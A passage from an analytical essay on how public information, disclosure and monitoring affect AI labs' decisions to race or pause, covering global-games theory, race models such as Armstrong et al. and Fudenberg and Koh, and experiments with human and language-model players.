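In their reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accept Svensson's conclusions but add two qualifications. The first is that publishing is better than silence only if α is greater than $\beta(2r-1)$, a threshold that is high when people care mostly about matching. At $r=0.9$, the public signal needs at least 80% of the private signal's precision. A chart half as precise as the private signal would raise the labs' average squared error from 1 to 1.42.

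Their other qualification applies when everyone's private information contains part of the same error, perhaps because they have all absorbed the same flawed conventional wisdom. In one case they calculate, a public body can publish either an estimate with an error variance of 0.5 that contains the shared error, or one with a variance of 1 that doesn't. With $r=0.5$, people's average squared error is 0.39 if they see the first and 0.35 if they see the second. The less precise estimate is better because its errors are independent of what people already believed. Svensson replies that a public body could average many private views, which would make the shared error a smaller part of its estimate, and that publishing its best estimate would then help.

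For AI labs, the answer probably depends on what the signal is about. A lab's unpublished tests of its own model are likely to be much better than an outsider's chart, so the original warning could apply if labs let the chart override those tests. But a lab has little private information about a rival's unreleased model, so even a crude public estimate may improve on what it knows. If labs' tests share the same mistakes, an evaluator with its own methods could be useful to them even if its results were noisier than theirs.

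This dispute is also hard to apply to labs because Morris and Shin, like Svensson, treat matching one another's actions as worthless to the group, which isn't true of a stag hunt. Angeletos and Pavan handle the general case by comparing how strongly people want to match one another with how strongly they would if they cared about everyone's payoff. When the group gains from coordination, relying heavily on public information can be efficient. But labs gain a lot from pausing together and may all lose from racing together, so the value of a signal that coordinates them also depends on which of the two it leads them to do.

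The case for openness may be weaker if the body that publishes information can also act on it. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) studies a central bank that both sets policy and makes announcements, and finds that the bank's ability to set policy considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's original conclusion. A government that can regulate labs would be in a similar position.

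### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested both parts of this theory on students. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) asked whether public information makes a group's behaviour less predictable, as it might if public information allowed several equilibria. They found only small differences in behaviour between public and private information.

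The details come from an earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002). The experiment had 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students, who chose repeatedly between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky one. The risky option paid $Y$ points, a random number between 10 and 90, but only if enough of the group chose it. The higher $Y$ was, the fewer students had to choose it. In most sessions, for example, ten of the fifteen had to choose it when $Y$ was 40. Everyone saw $Y$ exactly in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private estimate within 10 points of $Y$.

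Almost everyone used a threshold strategy, taking the risk when $Y$ or their estimate of it was high enough. Groups with public information began to succeed at values of $Y$ that were 2.45 points lower on average than groups with private information, which made a successful joint risk about three percentage points more likely. Their behaviour was also slightly easier to predict: the range of $Y$ in which the risk sometimes paid off and sometimes didn't was 2.6 points wide, compared with 3.7 for private information, although this difference was only borderline significant.

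Groups that faced identical rules settled on different thresholds. With a safe payment of 20 and the harder version of the risky option, the nine inexperienced groups with public information chose thresholds from 33 to 48. But the ten groups with private information were spread almost as widely, from 38 to 50, so public information can't have been the main reason for the differences. The average threshold was 40 with public information and 44 with private information. The global-game solution was 44, and the best threshold for the group would have been 20.

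These results are mildly reassuring about public information, but the students had a lot of practice. They made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds and learned after each round how many others had taken the risk. Labs deciding whether to join a pause would have few chances to practise like this. The experiment also never gave a student a public and a private signal at the same time, so it couldn't measure how people weigh one against the other.

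Cornand and Heinemann (2014) measured this in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information*. The 2010 working-paper version describes 18 sessions in Strasbourg with 288 participants, paired at random in each round. Both members of a pair saw the same public signal, and each also saw a private one. Every signal was a number within 10 of a hidden value. The participants then chose their own numbers and earned more the closer they came to the hidden value, their partner's choice, or both, depending on $r$. The two signals were equally precise, so the formula for the public signal's weight reduces to $1/(2-r)$.

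| Wish to match ($r$) | Weight on public signal in theory | Average weight observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The observed weights come from the 12 main sessions. Where Cornand and Heinemann split the rounds into halves, the weights are from the second half. In theory, people who care only about matching could coordinate in many ways, but following the public number is the obvious one, and it is the formula's limit as $r$ approaches 1.

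The participants relied more on the public signal as matching became more important, but the increase was much smaller than the theory predicts. At $r=0.5$ they gave it an extra weight of about 0.06, compared with 0.17 in equilibrium. At $r=0.25$ they behaved much as they did when they had no reason to match. The weights showed no sign of moving towards the equilibrium at either value as the participants gained experience.

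Part of the explanation seems to be that people reason only a step or two ahead. Someone who assumes that her partner will weight the two signals equally, and responds optimally, gives the public signal a weight of 0.625 at $r=0.5$. This is closer to what people did than the full equilibrium is. When Cornand and Heinemann asked participants what they thought their partners believed, participants also underestimated how much the public signal revealed about those beliefs. Even so, 38% of them wrote unprompted in a questionnaire that the public signal was the better guide to what their partner would do.

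Public information made a much larger difference when participants cared only about matching. In three sessions, pairs who had only private numbers earned an average of 10 points out of a possible 100. Later in the same sessions, pairs who also saw a public number earned 88. Practice probably explains some of the improvement, but in three other sessions, pairs who had only a public number earned 92 points before they had much practice.

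Cornand and Heinemann calculate that more precise public information always helps in Morris and Shin's model if people reason only as far as their participants seemed to. Limited reasoning therefore strengthens Svensson's case, since people who rely less on the public signal are less affected by its errors.

A frontier lab might rely on public signals more than these students did, because its executives have time and advisers to work out what a rival expects. But the students knew exactly how reliable each number was and how much they would earn by matching. A lab has to guess how accurate a benchmark chart is and how much its rivals care about matching what other labs do, and it may not know which of them have read the chart.

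## How learning a rival's position changes the care a lab takes

The last two sections mostly covered signals about danger. A lab can also use news of a rival's speed to estimate how far ahead or behind it is. Even a lab with no intention of pausing may respond by taking more or less care.

### When the smallest lead wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several labs racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a fixed capability, $c$, and chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is $c-s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

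A lab values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth $1-e$ to the lab, where $e$ is the lab's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. At $e=0$ the lab doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two labs, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth $s-\Delta$. Staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$, because the leader's AI works with probability $s$. The follower is indifferent when

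$$s-\Delta=(1-e)s, \quad\text{which gives}\quad s=\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses a safety of $\Delta/e$, because any more care would let the follower overtake it. If its lead $\Delta$ is larger than $e$, it chooses a safety of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. At that safety level, the follower would get 0.05 whether it overtook ($0.25-0.2$) or stayed behind ($0.2\times0.25$). A lead of 0.4 would raise the leader's safety to 0.5, and a lead of 0.8 would let it take every precaution. If the labs are exactly level, safety is zero and disaster is certain, however capable they are.

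Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use this to analyse a proposal that developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the winner gave half its prize to causes that both labs liked fairly well (an enmity of 0.2 towards the causes), the effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.44, and a leader ahead by 0.2 would choose a safety of 0.45 instead of 0.25.

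### How much the labs know

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In all three, each lab's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. A large $\mu$ means differences in capability matter a lot compared with what a lab can gain by skimping on safety.

In the first case, no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own, so all labs choose the same safety level $s$. With two labs, cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a lab's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more than losing. But the lab would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at $s = \mu/2e$, again capped at 1.

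In the second case, each lab knows only its own capability. A strong lab expects to win without cutting corners on safety, so it takes more care than a weak one. With two labs, a lab of capability $c$ chooses a safety level of $c/(1+e)$, up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give for two labs with an enmity of 0.8, averaged over all the capabilities the labs might have.

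| Range of capability ($\mu$) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases as labs learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Complete ignorance is safest in every row, which supports this, but public information is slightly safer than private information in the top two rows and more dangerous in the bottom two. They acknowledge in the body of the article that public information can be safer when both $\mu$ and enmity are low.

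When information is private, only weak labs take big risks, so the winner is careless only if both labs are weak. When information is public, the leader takes big risks if its rival is close behind, whether the two are strong or weak. The reversal happens because, as $\mu$ grows, the chance that both labs are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close together. Raising $\mu$ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter with private information and to a little over half with public information.

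The effect of adding labs also depends on whether information is public or private. With public information, adding labs always raises the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu=1$, going from two labs to five raises it from 42% to 67%. With private information, the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72% at $\mu=1$. At $\mu=5$, however, it lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five labs is unlikely to be weak.

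The result about complete ignorance is hard to apply because it assumes that a lab doesn't know even its own capability. Keeping rivals' benchmark scores out of the news wouldn't put a lab in that position. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Labs that now test their own models every week know far more, so the practical question for them is whether private or public information is safer.

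### What disclosure does to a particular race

The averages in the table don't show how much a lab's choice of safety depends on what it learns about its rival. For example, a leader with a capability of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.5 if it knows only its own capability. If it then learns that its rival is at 0.7, its lead is only 0.2 and it cuts its safety to 0.25. If it learns that the rival is at 0.5, it keeps its safety at 0.5, and if the rival is at 0.1, it chooses full safety.

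*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies these two opposing effects in a more general model. The players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, but the structure is the same. Disclosure makes rivals relax if it shows that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if it shows that they are close. Whether it helps on average depends on which effect is larger.

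Their main addition is luck. In the earlier model, the lab with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. In theirs, if one lab's score is ahead by $d$, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-md)}.$$

The decisiveness of the race, $m$, is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lab with a lead of 0.2 in the score wins 55% of the time at $m=1$, 77% at $m=6$ and 98% at $m=20$.

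Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with $\mu=1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes riskier than private information when $m$ is above 6. Complete ignorance is never riskier than private information, as in the earlier model.

Two labs that are exactly level show why luck matters so much. If one of them cuts its safety by $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $m\varepsilon/4$, and a win is worth $es$ more than a loss. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the lab would have won anyway. These balance when

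$$s=\frac{2}{me}.$$

If two labs are tied and their enmity is 0.8, each chooses a safety level of about 0.13 at $m=20$ and 0.42 at $m=6$, and both take full precautions if $m$ is 2.5 or less. A higher $m$ means that a lead matters more and luck matters less. A tie therefore makes disaster certain in the model where the smallest lead wins, but it is harmless if the race is mostly luck.

A change in decisiveness has less effect when information is private. A lab that doesn't know its rival's position has to allow for the possibility that the two are far apart and a little corner-cutting would make no difference. It therefore cuts safety less sharply than a lab that knows it is in a close race, and restores safety more slowly when winning becomes more a matter of luck.

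### How far the two models agree

The earlier model is the special case of the later one in which $m$ grows without limit, so that the lab with the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the leader's safety then becomes $\Delta/e$ again, and they give the follower's as $1-e$ times the leader's. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the follower chooses a safety of 0.05, which makes its score equal to the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

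The two articles disagree mostly because they assume different things about how much a small lead determines who wins. Armstrong and colleagues warn about a race in which the slightest edge is enough to win, which is where learning that a rival is close is most dangerous. If luck plays a large enough part, the same news does much less harm, while learning that a rival is far behind still lets the leader slow down.

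This is only part of the explanation. As the table showed, public information can be safer even when the smallest lead wins. For the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the earlier formulas give a risk of 49.5% under both private and public information. So the gap that opens above $m=6$ in their example should close again as decisiveness becomes extreme. The risk also depends on how widely capabilities vary and how much the labs mind losing.

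Nobody can measure $m$ for the AI race. It is probably low if several labs can sell similar models and a lab that falls a few months behind can catch up with its next release. It would be high if AI systems came to do most AI research, because a small lead might then compound until nobody could catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive early on, when nobody knows what will work, and grow more decisive as the remaining steps become clear.

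Labs' choices depend on how decisive they think the race is, and commentary can change that belief even if no lab's position has changed. In the second section's example, a forecast that whoever automates AI research first will stay ahead made labs more willing to race. Such a forecast would also raise their estimates of $m$, and labs that know they are close together would then take less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger in this way. They assume in their model that both sides know how decisive the race is, but they point out that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

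They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a lab in second place still trains and deploys powerful models. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each side gets less benefit from its own care and takes less of it. For example, with an enmity of 0.8 and complete ignorance, each side's chosen safety level falls by 40%, unless it was at its cap.

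In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot adjust after seeing what the other does. What each side knows is also fixed, although a real lab decides which results to publish.

### People racing for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time at some stage.

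Each participant ran a company racing against another participant's. In every round, each chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round, shown here with the participant's own first and the rival's second.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
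| **Participant plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. The participant who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they were level. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

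Two participants who always played Safe could each expect 59 points. Two who always played Unsafe could each expect 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%, so in the high-risk group they would lose most of what they could have earned by playing Safe.

Participants responded to the maximum risk much less than the stakes would suggest. From the second round on, they played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the data didn't support it. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. They also measured participants' appetite for risk beforehand with a choice between six gambles, but it didn't predict how participants played.

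The findings about rivals come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest finding is that people tended to copy a reckless opponent. Among participants who had just played Safe and were at an average position in the race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 65%. This estimate is less secure than it looks, because in the preregistered type of model, which lets each pair have its own general level of recklessness, the odds were only 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.057$).

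The effect in the title is weaker, and these results don't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move someone from 50% to 57%. This was barely significant ($p=0.048$), and not significant when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice ($p=0.11$). After a participant's own Unsafe round, the estimate was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. Position had no clear effect in a simpler analysis that averaged over all these situations.

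The effect of being behind is hard to measure partly because participants' positions depended on their own earlier choices. Unsafe play moves a company faster, so reckless participants tend to end up ahead, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Randomly assigning participants to be ahead or behind would avoid this problem.

The experiment also doesn't test the two models' main question. Every participant saw both companies' progress after every round, so there was no group with private information to compare them with. The models predict the most danger when two labs are level, with both labs taking more care as the gap widens, but the analysis fitted a single trend from far behind to far ahead. That trend couldn't have detected a peak in danger when the companies were level.

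### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two-player race with AI language models as the players. It compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with the 340 complete human sequences. The two researchers behind the human study were also part of this team.

Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 played it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average.

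People and models can have similar averages and still behave differently. Pham and colleagues used a clustering method on all the sequences and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three and every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences didn't fit any common pattern.

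The models also differed in what they reacted to. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was, and the opponent's last move hardly mattered. For two of the Gemini models, the best predictor was the level of risk.

Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised the models' rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, a measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference. A measured trait isn't the same as an instruction, but the contrast means that a simulated executive may mostly act out the description it was given.

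It is also unclear how well the seven models in the main comparison understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models may do better, but the test didn't include them. The researchers also say that language models' play is no replacement for human participants.

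Some of the models also played races with three to five companies. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which looks like a fear of falling behind. With a description that favoured risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably reflects the problem described above, because the companies that took the most risks had pulled ahead.

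### Role-playing the race

In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, people play governments and AI companies trying to develop transformative AI. Players have many more options than in the experiments, including espionage, treaties and war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's three lead facilitators learned from running it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024.

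Companies in the games generally raced each other. They told governments that safety mattered to them but often gave it low priority internally. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, which is the most dangerous situation in the first model above. Governments usually had to impose cooperation, and even when players agreed to slow down, trust was difficult and deception common. Players also spied on one another constantly to learn more about their rivals than they had been told, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in any game.

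These observations help identify possibilities that a simple model leaves out, such as a lab that learns a rival is ahead and steals the rival's AI model. They are weak evidence of how likely those possibilities are. The findings rest on the facilitators' memories, although an independent specialist collected them through structured interviews. The game is also built around a race and is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Players told that they are in a race for transformative AI can be expected to race, and a facilitator who is worried about racing may notice it more readily than cooperation.

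### Whether other people can stand in for executives

The online participants were 28 years old on average, 44% were South African, and they played for a few pounds. The people who run frontier labs decide about billions of dollars, answer to advisers, boards and investors, and have known some of their rivals for years. They have also chosen to lead companies in a race, so they may be unusually competitive, or unusually convinced that somebody else winning would be bad.

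The differences between the game and a real AI race are probably a bigger problem than the differences between the participants and AI developers. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a real AI disaster could harm a lab whoever caused it. Participants also gained nothing from a rival's safe success, couldn't talk to each other, and knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, real races involve many more actors, uncertain capabilities, regulation and reputations.

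The tendency to copy an opponent is the finding most likely to carry over to AI labs. People do the same in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, and it makes sense for anyone who would lose by being careful alone. An executive who learns that a rival has cut its safety testing has a similar reason to follow. The size of the effect probably won't carry over, since it depends on payoffs the researchers chose. The finding that people took about as much risk at 90% as at 60% probably won't either, because participants with £2 at stake and twenty minutes to spend had little reason to calculate the odds, whereas a company could hire someone to do it.

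## What changes when a lab can see whether its rival has stopped

In the race models of the previous section, each lab chose its level of care once and couldn't react to its rival. If labs can watch each other, one can stop and count on its rival to notice and stop too. This works only if the rival notices in time and is then willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh study both conditions in *Racing to Ruin*. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they let firms pause and start again.

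### Why a race that everyone can watch has a limit

In the earlier paper, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can end both firms' profits forever. The chance of a disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on the leader's technology. Once both firms have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

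When a firm's rival has just stopped level with it, advancing a little further raises the firm's profits at some percentage rate but exposes all its future profits to the hazard. The firm continues only while that growth rate is above the hazard. The ceiling is the point at which the two become equal.

Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling and one stops. The other sees this immediately and stops too, because going on is no longer worth the risk. The first firm can predict this, so it knows it can end the race by stopping. It would do worse by going on, because advancing wouldn't be worth the risk even if its rival stood still, and its rival may be advancing too. No equilibrium therefore goes beyond the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the remaining ones will see it, down to the last.

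The firms need no agreement for this, but the ceiling can be very high. In one example, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 a year by making its product more valuable, plus another 0.5 by winning market share when the firms are level. (The paper gives no unit of time, so all the examples here use years.) The hazard starts at 0.2 a year, grows at a rate of 0.4, and reaches the ceiling of 0.8 after about 3.5 years. By then, there is a 78% chance that disaster has already struck.

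If the two firms could commit to the same stopping date, they would ignore the 0.5, because neither gains market share when both advance. They would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh compute for this case, however, both firms continue to the ceiling.

### Slow news and the wish to stop second

Now suppose news of a stop reaches the rival only after a random delay. Until it does, the firm that stopped loses profits to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues.

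Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of $\alpha=0.5$, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of $\beta=0.25$, the hazard is constant at $\lambda=1$, and the discount rate is $r=0.1$. Since the hazard is above 0.5, both firms would stop at once if they could see each other. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, while racing until disaster strikes is worth 1.2 times. (The example breaks one of the paper's stated conditions, that $r$ be greater than $\alpha-\beta$, but the formulas used here don't seem to need it.)

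Racing forever becomes self-enforcing when the average delay is longer than

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha},$$

which is 15 years in this example. Beyond that, a firm whose rival will race until it hears of a stop does best to race too, and disaster is certain. This is only the worst equilibrium, since others in which both firms stop still exist. If news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

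Fifteen years is a generous limit on the delay. A firm that stops then has only a 6% chance of its rival finding out before a disaster, but it is still willing to stop because a safe future is worth over eight times as much as racing. The limit is shorter for less dangerous technology and less patient firms. At a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.5, it is about 17 months.

Even when every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, each would prefer that the other stop first. The firm that stops second has better technology, and it keeps that lead because stopping is permanent. Both may therefore continue past the ceiling. This incentive is limited because the second firm gains only what it can build before it learns that the first has stopped. Learning sooner reduces that gain, while both firms lose value at a steady rate for as long as they both continue.

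Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on how far past the ceiling the firms go on average. In their example, the limit is about five months if news takes a week to arrive and two weeks if it takes a day. The true overshoot may be much smaller, but at a hazard of 1 per year, a five-month overshoot could mean a one-in-three chance of disaster.

### A rival that might never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A lab would also behave this way if its investors or government would never let it stop, so the label can be too harsh. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

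The table gives a firm's payoffs in the same example, in multiples of its current annual profit, when news takes two years on average.

| What happens | Rival is willing to stop | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops on the same day as a willing rival would | 10 | 0.7 |
| Firm waits for proof, though a willing rival would stop today | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Firm stops first, while a willing rival waits for proof | 3.2 | 0.7 |
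| Firm waits for proof, and so does a willing rival | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When trust is below 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Even if a firm expects a willing rival to stop today, the rival is so unlikely to be willing that the firm prefers to wait until it sees the rival stop. The rival reasons the same way, so neither firm stops.

Between 9% and 17%, there are two kinds of equilibrium. If both firms expect a willing firm to stop on a particular day, both stop that day, because waiting for proof would mean an average of two more years of danger. If each expects the other to wait, both race forever, because neither trusts the other enough to stop first.

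Above 17% trust, stopping first is worth the risk, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two willing firms may still both fail to stop, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust grows, to at most 4.4% at 50% trust.

These thresholds are low because the example assumes a high hazard of 1. If the hazard is 0.6, the intermediate zone disappears, and every equilibrium ends in disaster unless trust is at least 38%.

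### When faster news does harm

Faster detection can do harm when trust is fairly low, such as 8.3% in the example with a hazard of 1.

If news that a rival has stopped takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive, willing firms can still stop together on a day they both expect, because waiting for proof is so dangerous that each would rather stop without it. If the delay is shorter, waiting is safe enough that each firm prefers to keep going until it hears that its rival has stopped, so they no longer stop together. Stopping first is still not worth the risk, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

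This remains true until the delay falls below about seven months. A firm can then stop first and expect a willing rival to find out and follow before much harm is done. If trust is below about 5%, even instant news isn't enough.

Faster news does harm only within a narrow range of trust. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, that range is about 7% to 12% in this example, and 34% to 42% at a hazard of 0.6. Labs with more trust than that go directly from needing an agreed date to being willing to stop first when news gets faster.

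### When firms can pause and resume

Real labs can restart after a pause, so the ceiling may not apply to them. Fudenberg and Koh say that if stopping is reversible, threats to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling or support stopping well before it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can choose any speed from zero to full at any time. Safety research advances on its own at a fixed fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. A disaster can strike only when the leading firm's technology is further along than safety research, but then it can strike even if both firms are paused. Two firms that start level with safety research can avoid all danger by moving at the same speed as it does, which the paper calls pacing.

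Take a benchmark in which safety moves at half the firms' top speed, so $g=0.5$. If both firms race, each one's profits grow at a net rate of 0.2 a year, and the discount rate is 0.3. If both pace, profits grow half as fast, so pacing is worth $1/(0.3-0.1)=5$ times current annual profit. If both race with a constant hazard $\lambda$, racing is worth

$$\frac{1}{0.3-0.2+\lambda}.$$

The two outcomes are equal in value at a hazard of 0.1 a year, and above that pacing is worth more. This comparison doesn't show that firms would choose the better outcome. The equilibrium conditions depend on what a firm could gain by changing its own speed.

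The paper puts the boundaries at hazards of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$. The net growth of 0.2 gives only the difference $\alpha-\beta$, so calculating the upper boundary also requires the value of $\alpha$. If a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 0.6 ($\alpha$) and its rival's lowers them at 0.4 ($\beta$), then with $g = 0.5$ the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.3.

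| Hazard when ahead of safety | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.35 | 5 | 2.2 | Pacing only |

Below the lower boundary, pacing fails because a firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing alone. The firm's profits are at least as high as if both raced, and the danger is no greater because its rival can't go faster than it does.

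Between the boundaries, racing continues even though both firms would prefer to pace. If two evenly matched firms are racing and one slows down, the other takes the lead and the danger continues. A firm that is already ahead can instead wait at the safe level until its rival catches up. In the benchmark, a firm with a lead of one year's progress gains two safe years this way, but giving up the lead lowers its later profits by 45%. At a hazard of 0.2, two years of racing carry a 33% chance of disaster, so the firm does better to keep its lead. At 0.35, the chance rises to 50%, and the firm does better to wait.

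Even a small loss from slowing down alone can be enough to make a firm race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that paces against a rival determined to race loses only 1.5% of its value. The leader therefore races, although both firms would do better if both paced.

Even a firm that follows the pacing strategy won't pause if safety research is too far behind. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched firms in the benchmark with a hazard of 0.2 would pause only if safety research could catch up within about 1.6 years, and would otherwise race.

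Those results cover strategies that depend only on where the firms and safety research currently stand. If firms can also respond to what happened earlier, they can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone stops pacing. But such threats can also support riskier arrangements, so firms that learn to cooperate won't necessarily choose the safest way to do it. In the benchmark with a hazard of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

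### Progress that nobody outside can see

All of this assumes that each firm can see its rival's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that see each other's models only when they are deployed, some time after they are built. A firm can then race in secret until its first faster model appears. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead the rival can't close.

The higher the hazard, the longer the lag pacing can survive between one lab building a model and its rival learning of it. In the benchmark with $\alpha=0.6$, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of six months at a hazard of 0.12 and 2.9 years at 0.2. At 0.3 or above, pacing survives any lag. Joint racing is an equilibrium outcome however long the lag is. The paper mentions letting outside evaluators work inside labs as a remedy, which would shorten the lag.

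The delay in seeing a rival's internal progress matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Labs that consider the danger moderate may need to see one another's progress within months, though they could tolerate a good deal of secrecy if they agreed it was extreme.

In this version of the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the lab deploys it. In reality, a lab can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, which would make secret racing more rewarding. An unreleased system can also be dangerous, and a lab that raced in secret would then face the risk before it earned anything. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

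### A model in which a larger disaster doesn't deter

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, greater danger generally makes firms more willing to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a working paper first circulated in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion. Whoever deploys advanced AI first pays a cost $I$ and wins a prize $V$ if the AI is safe, which has probability $\pi$. If it isn't safe, both players lose $D$. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

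$$\text{leader: } \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

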